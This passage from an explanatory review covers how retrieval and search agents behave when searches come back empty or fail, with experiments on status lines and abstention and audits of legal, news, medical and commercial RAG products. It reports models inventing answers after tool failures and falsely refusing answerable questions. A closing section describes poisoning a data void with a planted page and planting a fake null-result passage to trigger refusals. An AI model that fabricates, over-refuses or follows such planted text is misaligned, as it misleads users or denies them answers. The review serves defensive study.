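The status instruction reduced dishonest responses from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to six (0.87%). Ninety-two responses improved and one got worse. An instruction to verify the tool's output, without a named failure status, reduced the rate only to 6.54%. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool's output with one to verify it reduced the rate to 4.51%. The researchers conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering, which fits the null-result experiments, where the directive that offered "unknown" worked best. However, the status instruction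 lists most of the failures in the benchmark, which may account for part of the difference.

A program can also check for the line before showing the answer to a user. Between 99.69% and 99.89% of responses marked FAILED reported the failure honestly, while 45.8% to 49.1% of responses that omitted the line contained a fabrication.

Developers who rely on a ready-made agent framework probably don't have such a rule in their prompt. The researchers audited the prompts that nine frameworks supply and found that none specified what to do when a tool fails. They tested three of these prompts, and the dishonest rate was 24.67% with CrewAI's, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 12.06% with smolagents'. Adding the status line reduced the rate to 3.56% for LlamaIndex and 5.81% for smolagents. For CrewAI, it fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the eight systems that the researchers had set aside for testing. The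 line helped less with these prompts than with the researchers' own.

Every tool result in the benchmark is unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would get a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't measure how often the status line causes false refusals. A smaller comparison tested three other models without the status line, so the line's effect is known for only one model. One annotator checked the grader on 30 responses.

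### Instructions to abstain

The instruction in Chandradevan and colleagues' system prompt had a small effect, but similar instructions worked almost perfectly in another experiment. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. When given five highly ranked passages that lacked the answer, models told to abstain if the context was insufficient answered at most 1% of the questions.

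The response format may explain much of the contrast. The software required Setiawan's models to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain" before writing anything else. Even without an instruction to abstain, they answered fewer than 4% of these questions in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Like the status line, the field presents abstention as a normal response. The models also received a fixed set of passages and could not search again. No experiment has yet varied the field alone, so its effect is untested.

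The instruction often failed when a passage was misleading. Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, such as another singer's name. The models then answered 41.6% of the questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted one. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the passage was sufficient lowered the share of questions they answered only to 37.8%.

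This limits null results too, because even a perfect sufficiency detector would let through a passage with a false answer. Setiawan also tried comparing the answer from the passages with the model's answer from memory and abstaining when they conflicted. The rate fell to 13.3%, but when the passages were good, the system refused about half of the questions the model had answered correctly. This check is even less useful for a private collection, since the model has little relevant memory to compare with.

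### Agents that keep searching

Agents need a stopping rule as well as a way to abstain. *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that an agent may discover the reason to abstain only by using its tools, sometimes after it has taken an action it can't undo. A search agent can also use up its budget without answering.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun et al., 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that have no valid answer. Of these, 486 contain a false premise, 317 ask for something unknown, and 86 omit necessary details. Each question links the flawed step to other steps that a model can resolve by searching. The models could search Wikipedia up to eight times and were not instructed to abstain. A response counted as successful only if the model declined to answer, qualified its answer or asked for clarification, and did so for the right reason.

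The best model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, succeeded on 42.9% of the questions. Access to search lowered the success rate of the other nine models. Search reversed 20 to 67% of the correct refusals that the models gave without it, and it corrected only 4 to 17% of their other responses.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave unsupported answers to 72.7% of the questions and almost never ran out of searches. Qwen3.6-27B gave unsupported answers to only 26.1%, but on 54.8% it used up its searches without giving a final response. A test that counted only unsupported answers would rank Qwen3.6-27B well ahead, although it correctly declined to answer less often than GPT-5.4 (16.2% against 25.2%).

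In 12 to 58% of the cases where a model had retrieved or stated sufficient evidence that the question was flawed, it kept searching anyway. When models did decline, they gave the right reason at least 84.7% of the time. Xie and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is committing to a refusal. However, their questions are themselves flawed. Continuing to search, at least for a few attempts, is more reasonable when there is an index gap, because the question is valid and may have an answer elsewhere.

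Models may keep searching even when they have the answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, put the passage that answered the question into the prompt of Nemotron, an open model, and also let it search. In 19 of 51 attempts, it used up its searches and returned nothing. In a separate test without search, where the prompt held related passages that lacked the answer, Nemotron abstained in 0.6% of its responses, compared with 57.8% for Gemma 4 31B. Most of those prompts also contained a wrong answer from earlier in the conversation, which probably made abstention less likely.

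Models can also search more without becoming more cautious. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), agents had to decide whether to carry out an action when a necessary record was missing. Adding irrelevant material led three models to make 1.0 to 1.2 more information requests per task, but did not clearly change how often they carried out the action.

### A response format for three outcomes

These results suggest a format that distinguishes between an empty search, a failed search and an incomplete result. When the player from the earlier example asks whether copper horse armor would let a horse survive three arrows, the tool, here called search_wiki, could return one of these responses.

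| Field | Nothing found | Search failed | Found but insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | nothing_found | search_failed | insufficient |
| Reason | The search found no passage that helps answer the question. | The server rejected the search because of a rate limit. | The passages cover arrow damage and horse health, but not copper horse armor. |
| Scope | Wiki pages as of 31 March 2025. Newer items may exist. | No pages searched. | Wiki pages as of 31 March 2025. Newer items may exist. |
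| Evidence | None | None | The sentences on arrow damage and horse health, with their page names |
| Missing | Everything needed | Unknown | Armor points of copper horse armor |
| Next step | Call search_wiki once more with different words. If that finds nothing, answer "unknown". | Call search_wiki again with the same query. | Search for the missing fact. If that fails, report the evidence and name what is missing. |

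The "nothing found" response uses the directive wording and omits the retrieved passages. It refers only to this search, not the whole collection, because the tool can't determine whether the answer is missing from the index or the search failed to find it. The response includes the date to discourage the model from denying the question's premise, though no experiment has tested whether this works.

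A search that fails needs different instructions from one that finds nothing. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested error messages on five OpenAI models that could act only through the supplied tools. When a rate limit blocked a call, the models recovered in 6% of trials after the message "Wait before retrying." and in 88% after a message that named the call to repeat. The repeated call always succeeded immediately in these tests, but a real rate limit may still block it. A real tool should wait for the limit to pass before telling the model to call again, or handle the retry itself.

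The next step must also be something the agent can do. Xu and Wu found that agents recovered from an expired login in 82% of trials when the message stated only the cause. Adding a terminal command that the agents couldn't run reduced this to 45%, and for GPT-6 Astra the rate fell from 75% to 6%, although a working login tool was available.

The "insufficient" response is the least tested of the three. The soft warning failed when the irrelevant passages stayed in the context, so this format includes only the sentences that support part of the answer. A detector that lists missing facts could fill in the "missing" field. If the detector wrongly reports a missing fact, the agent may withhold an answer it already has, so developers should test this response on answerable questions too.

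The agent's reply can begin with a status line: answered, partial, not found or search failed. The software around the agent should limit the number of searches and then request a final reply with one of these labels. Chandradevan and colleagues similarly requested a final answer after the eighth search. If a model tends to answer from memory, the system prompt also has to state whether that is allowed, and the reply should mark any such answer as having no source in the collection.

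## What audits and reports of deployed systems show

In most of the experiments so far, researchers controlled the search, the prompt or both. A customer who buys a finished product usually controls neither, and may not see the retrieved passages or know what makes the product decline to answer. Auditors therefore ask the product questions and grade its responses. This measures how often the product answers without support, but often doesn't reveal the cause.

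### Eighteen questions the documents could not answer

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents. They took 1,000 short factual questions from a public test, SimpleQA Verified, collected one web page for each, and loaded all 1,000 pages into every product.

A check found that 18 of the pages lacked the fact needed to answer their question. The researchers hadn't planned these gaps, but they kept the 18 questions and called them canaries. They ran every question three times, so each product had 54 canary trials. The paper infers from the gaps that no document in the collection supports an answer to a canary, though a gap in the question's own page doesn't entirely rule out that another page mentions the fact.

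| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Canary trials declined | 42 | 1 | 45 |
| Canary trials answered correctly | 6 | 33 | 6 |
| Canary trials answered wrongly | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Share of canary trials answered | 22.2% | 98.1% | 16.7% |
| Answerable questions declined | about 1.9% | about 0.1% | about 9.8% |
| Accuracy of all answers given | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

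The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they differed greatly in when they declined. All 53 of Gemini's answers to canary questions were failures by the grounding standard. If the product may answer from memory, 33 were successes, but the remaining 20 (about 38%) were still wrong, compared with about 2% of its answers to the other questions. Google's metadata listed retrieved text for nearly every request, so checking it would not have alerted a developer to the higher error rate on canary questions.

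CustomGPT.ai declined the most canary trials, but it also refused almost a tenth of the answerable questions. Because answerable questions far outnumbered canary trials, about 87% of its refusals were for questions the documents answered. OpenAI's product declined nearly as many canary trials and wrongly refused about a fifth as many answerable questions.

The researchers are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They disclose this and have released their logs. They also hid the product names from the three language models that graded the answers, and their own product didn't get the best overall score.

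The products also received different prompts. Those for OpenAI and Gemini included a sentence to use when declining to answer. CustomGPT.ai doesn't accept an instruction with each request, so it never received that sentence, and the researchers discovered this only after the test. Its refusals therefore reflect its default behavior, while Gemini answered almost everything despite an instruction to decline.

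The logs give only limited evidence about causes. Of CustomGPT.ai's 289 false refusals, 258 came without citations, and the researchers conclude that the product declines to answer when its search returns nothing. But a refusal has nothing to cite, so it could lack citations even when the search returned text. In earlier pilot runs, the researchers read the retrieved text and found that it contained the answer in about a third of the product's failures.

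### The penalty and the size of the sample

Do Rosario and colleagues score a correct answer as 1 point, a wrong answer as −4 and an abstention as 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 80%, according to the formula of Kalai and colleagues. Any answer to a canary scores −4, even if it is correct. The products weren't told about the scoring, so the scores measure their usual behavior. The last row of the table shows the scores recalculated with 1 point for each correct canary answer.

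| Penalty for a wrong answer | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| 9 | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 |
| 9, correct canary answers accepted | 0.777 | 0.698 | 0.665 |

Gemini has the highest accuracy, but it falls behind OpenAI when each wrong answer loses one point and behind CustomGPT.ai when each loses nine points. The drop behind CustomGPT.ai depends on the canary rule. If correct answers from memory count as correct, Gemini stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai even at the highest penalty. The scoring of the 18 canaries, which are less than 2% of the questions, therefore determines which product comes last at that penalty.

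The test used too few questions to establish anything but large differences between the systems. The paper gives 95% intervals of 13 to 35% for OpenAI's canary rate, 9 to 29% for CustomGPT.ai's and 90 to nearly 100% for Gemini's. These intervals treat the 54 trials as independent, but repeating a question usually gave the same result.

If each question is counted once, CustomGPT.ai answered three of 18 and OpenAI answered four. The intervals then widen to about 6 to 39% and 9 to 45%, which is too wide to rank these two products. Gemini declined one canary in one of its three attempts. Even if that question counts as declined, Gemini's interval starts at about 74%, so the difference between Gemini and the other two products is real for questions of this kind.

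The result may not hold for other questions, because these were short and about public facts, which a model may know from training. The researchers expect that a product that always answers would invent facts about private documents, but they didn't test this. The model family alone also can't explain the product's behavior, because the older Gemini 2.5 Flash declined most of the unanswerable questions in the *Minecraft* experiment, which used a different prompt and collection.

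### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have advertised that retrieval prevents invented answers. LexisNexis, for example, promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025) tested that claim on three products.

The researchers registered 202 questions before running the test. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded every response by hand. Another grader checked 48 responses without seeing the first grades, and the two sets of grades agreed on 85.4% of them.

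A response counts as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support what it says. A response is incomplete if the product refuses to answer, gives an irrelevant answer or states something correct without a citation. The causes in the last two rows can overlap.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
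| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

The incomplete row mixes refusals with correct answers that lack citations, so it gives only an upper limit on how often each product declined. Many of Ask Practical Law AI's refusals may have been correct. Unlike the other two products, it searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes, so its sources probably lacked the answers to many of the questions.

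Ask Practical Law AI often declined to answer, but among its responses that were either accurate or hallucinated, nearly half were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. A product can refuse often and still give many unsupported answers, because it may decline the wrong questions.

The researchers could identify likely causes from the documents each product retrieved, though they could not see which parts of them the model received. Multiplying the rows of the table suggests that poor retrieval contributed to a hallucination on 6 to 8% of the questions for every product. Westlaw's higher total came mostly from reasoning errors, which affected about 20% of its responses. It often found relevant documents but misread them, for instance by attributing a defendant's statement to the court. Better detection of empty retrieval would not have prevented such errors.

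Magesh and colleagues say that the Lexis+ AI and Westlaw databases contain, in principle, all the documents needed for the study's questions. The tools' retrieval failures were therefore mostly failures to find documents that were in the databases. For example, when asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, a different legal term. After the search failed, the model answered when it should have reported that the source didn't cover the doctrine.

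In another example, from outside the 202 questions, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, so there was no correct document to find. The product returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge. It was probably the closest match because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the short court order used the word "judge" nine times. The link worked, but the citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the document existed.

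These figures describe products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions. The questions were also deliberately difficult, so the rates don't estimate how often lawyers get a false answer in ordinary use.

### AI search engines and news articles

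The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools in February 2025, as reported in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave every tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 questions. For every excerpt, an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

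The tools answered more than 60% of the questions incorrectly. Perplexity's error rate was 37%, and Grok 3's was 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Zero refusals in 200 questions suggests that its true refusal rate was below about 2%. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, declined more questions than it answered.

An error in this test doesn't always mean the search failed. Grok 3 sometimes identified the correct article and then invented its web address, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages. But a tool that hasn't found the article should abstain whatever the reason, so the test can expose failures to abstain without identifying their cause.

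Publishers can ask a company to keep its crawler, the program that collects web pages, off their sites. The researchers expected a tool to find articles on sites that allowed its crawler, and so to answer questions about those articles and decline questions about the rest.

Publishers' crawler settings did not reliably predict which articles the chatbots could identify. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked its crawler. It may have ignored the block or found the text elsewhere, such as in a copy on another site. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's search crawler, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten articles. An auditor who assumes that blocked sites are missing from the index will therefore mislabel some results.

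Copilot's refusals are also hard to interpret. No publisher in the test blocked its crawler, so blocking probably doesn't explain the missing answers. Its search may have missed the articles, or the model may have refused after finding them. Some of Gemini's refusals were unrelated to retrieval. It declined excerpts that seemed political and cited a restriction on election topics. A count of refusals should separate such restrictions from reports that a search found nothing.

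The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones than the free versions, because they declined to answer less often. This is the trade-off between accuracy and abstention again, though paying customers may expect fewer errors. The researchers asked each question only once, so a repeat could give different results. They also tested the tools on identifying quotations, which is an unusual use.

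### Medical questions with passages graded by experts

In the legal and news audits, researchers could not examine every passage that reached the model. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) could, because they built the system themselves. Their study is therefore not an audit of a product, although they based the system's design on a review of 29 published medical systems.

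The system searched PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and a collection of teaching articles. For each of 200 questions, it passed the 16 highest-ranked passages to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Half the questions came from patients, and the other half resembled cases from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers also ran both models without retrieval.

Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments. They compared each passage with a list of statements that a complete answer must include. They counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported at least one statement.

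| | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage in the top 16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Questions whose top passage was irrelevant | 63% | 82% | – |
| Required statements supported by some passage | 40% | 26% | 33% |

Retrieval was empty for 31% of the questions, meaning that none of the required statements had even partial support. The share without sufficient context was probably higher, because a single partly supported statement kept a question from being counted as empty, and two thirds of all required statements had no support. The study doesn't separate gaps in the collection from search misses, but some failures were clearly closer to search misses. For example, a question about whether poison ivy is contagious returned pages about a comic-book character, which Llama then described.

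The experts graded relevance, citations, accuracy and completeness, but not abstention, so the study doesn't show how often the models declined to answer. When the passages lacked a required statement, both models continued to answer largely from memory. GPT-4o still covered 62.1% of those statements, slightly less than the 64.2% it covered without retrieval. Llama's coverage fell from 51.3% without retrieval to 44.8% with it.

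Readers could not see this from the citations. GPT-4o gave an average of 4.9 references per question, of which 2.6 pointed to irrelevant passages and 1.8 to relevant ones. Yet 95.2% of its statements that cited irrelevant passages were true, compared with 97.1% of those that cited relevant ones. For Llama, the figures were 85.5% and 93.8%. An accuracy test would therefore miss most of GPT-4o's unsupported citations. Under the legal study's definition, a true statement with such a citation is still a hallucination.

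Llama also supplied references that weren't among the retrieved passages. These made up 37.8% of its references, and the researchers could not find 77.2% of this group online. The figures for GPT-4o were 10.2% and 13.3%. A system can catch this error without judging any text, by checking that every citation matches a retrieved passage.

Without special training, GPT-4o kept only 32% of the relevant passages when asked to pick them out. Llama trained on the experts' labels kept 66%, but about 41% of the passages it kept were irrelevant. Filtering passages with this trained model and rewriting the queries raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on one set of exam questions, but GPT-4o didn't improve on three of the five sets. These tests measured correct answers, so they don't show whether the filter would help a model abstain.

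### What developers can set and record

Buyers of closed products often can't check the settings behind these results. Magesh and colleagues could not determine what similarity thresholds the legal tools used or how many passages each one retrieved. Developers who build their own systems have to choose these settings themselves.

The *RAG Failure Mode Checklist* in the documentation for LlamaIndex, a widely used toolkit, lists retrieval of superficially relevant passages as the first failure mode. It recommends discarding passages that score below a relevance threshold, but it gives no default threshold and advises developers to test different values on labeled questions.

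Its other remedies for this failure are adding a reranker, retrieving more initial results, and combining keyword and embedding search. All of these can help when the search misses an answer that is in the index, but not when the index lacks the answer. A reranker can reject every passage only if the developer adds a score cutoff.

The checklist also recommends telling the model to use only the supplied context, but it doesn't recommend a response for when the context lacks the answer. The audit of framework prompts found a similar gap in the toolkit's ready-made prompt, which had no instruction for what to do when a tool fails.

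Deployment errors can cause empty retrieval regardless of the question. A new release may start before its documents have loaded, or point to the wrong index. LlamaIndex suggests running a question with a known answer after every release and stopping the release if the index is empty or too small. Without that check, the fault could go unnoticed because a model answering from memory would still give users fluent answers.

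The checklist recommends recording the question, the retrieved passages, their scores, the index version and the final prompt for each bad answer. A developer can then read the passages first. If they contain the answer, the problem lies with the model. If not, the developer can look for the answer in the collection to tell whether the index lacks it or the search missed it.

Even with complete records, the choice of error labels affects the totals. Leung and colleagues sort failures into 16 types. The examples for four of these are questions the system should have declined, but only one of the four is called abstention failure. In another example, the system had to name the stock exchange where a company called Retail Emporium trades. The documents didn't contain the answer, but irrelevant passages mentioned New York, so the model answered with the New York Stock Exchange. Leung and colleagues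 list this as a reranking error.

That label correctly identifies where the irrelevant passages entered, but the model also failed to abstain. A developer who counted only errors labeled "abstention failure" would underestimate how often this happens. It is safer to record separately, for every question, whether the passages were sufficient and whether the system answered.

### When someone plants the best match

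None of these audits tested a collection that an attacker had altered. Empty retrieval makes such an attack easier, because a planted page doesn't have to outrank a good source if none exists. On a subject with few reliable pages, known as a data void, a single page that repeats a likely question and gives a false answer could rank first.

A sufficiency check would not stop this, and in Setiawan's experiment an instruction to abstain often failed against planted answers too. Protecting against them requires other evidence, such as who published the page, when it appeared and whether an independent source agrees.

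An attacker could also try to cause a false refusal by planting a passage that imitates a null result and states that no reliable information exists. The model might then repeat this instead of using the other passages. The experiments with null results suggest that this could work on some models, though probably less well while the ordinary passages remain in place.

A system can reduce the risk by keeping search status separate from document text. The search software should set the status field itself, and the prompt should state that a claim inside a passage can't change it. If a passage includes a claim that nothing was found but the status field shows results, the software can flag the conflict for review.
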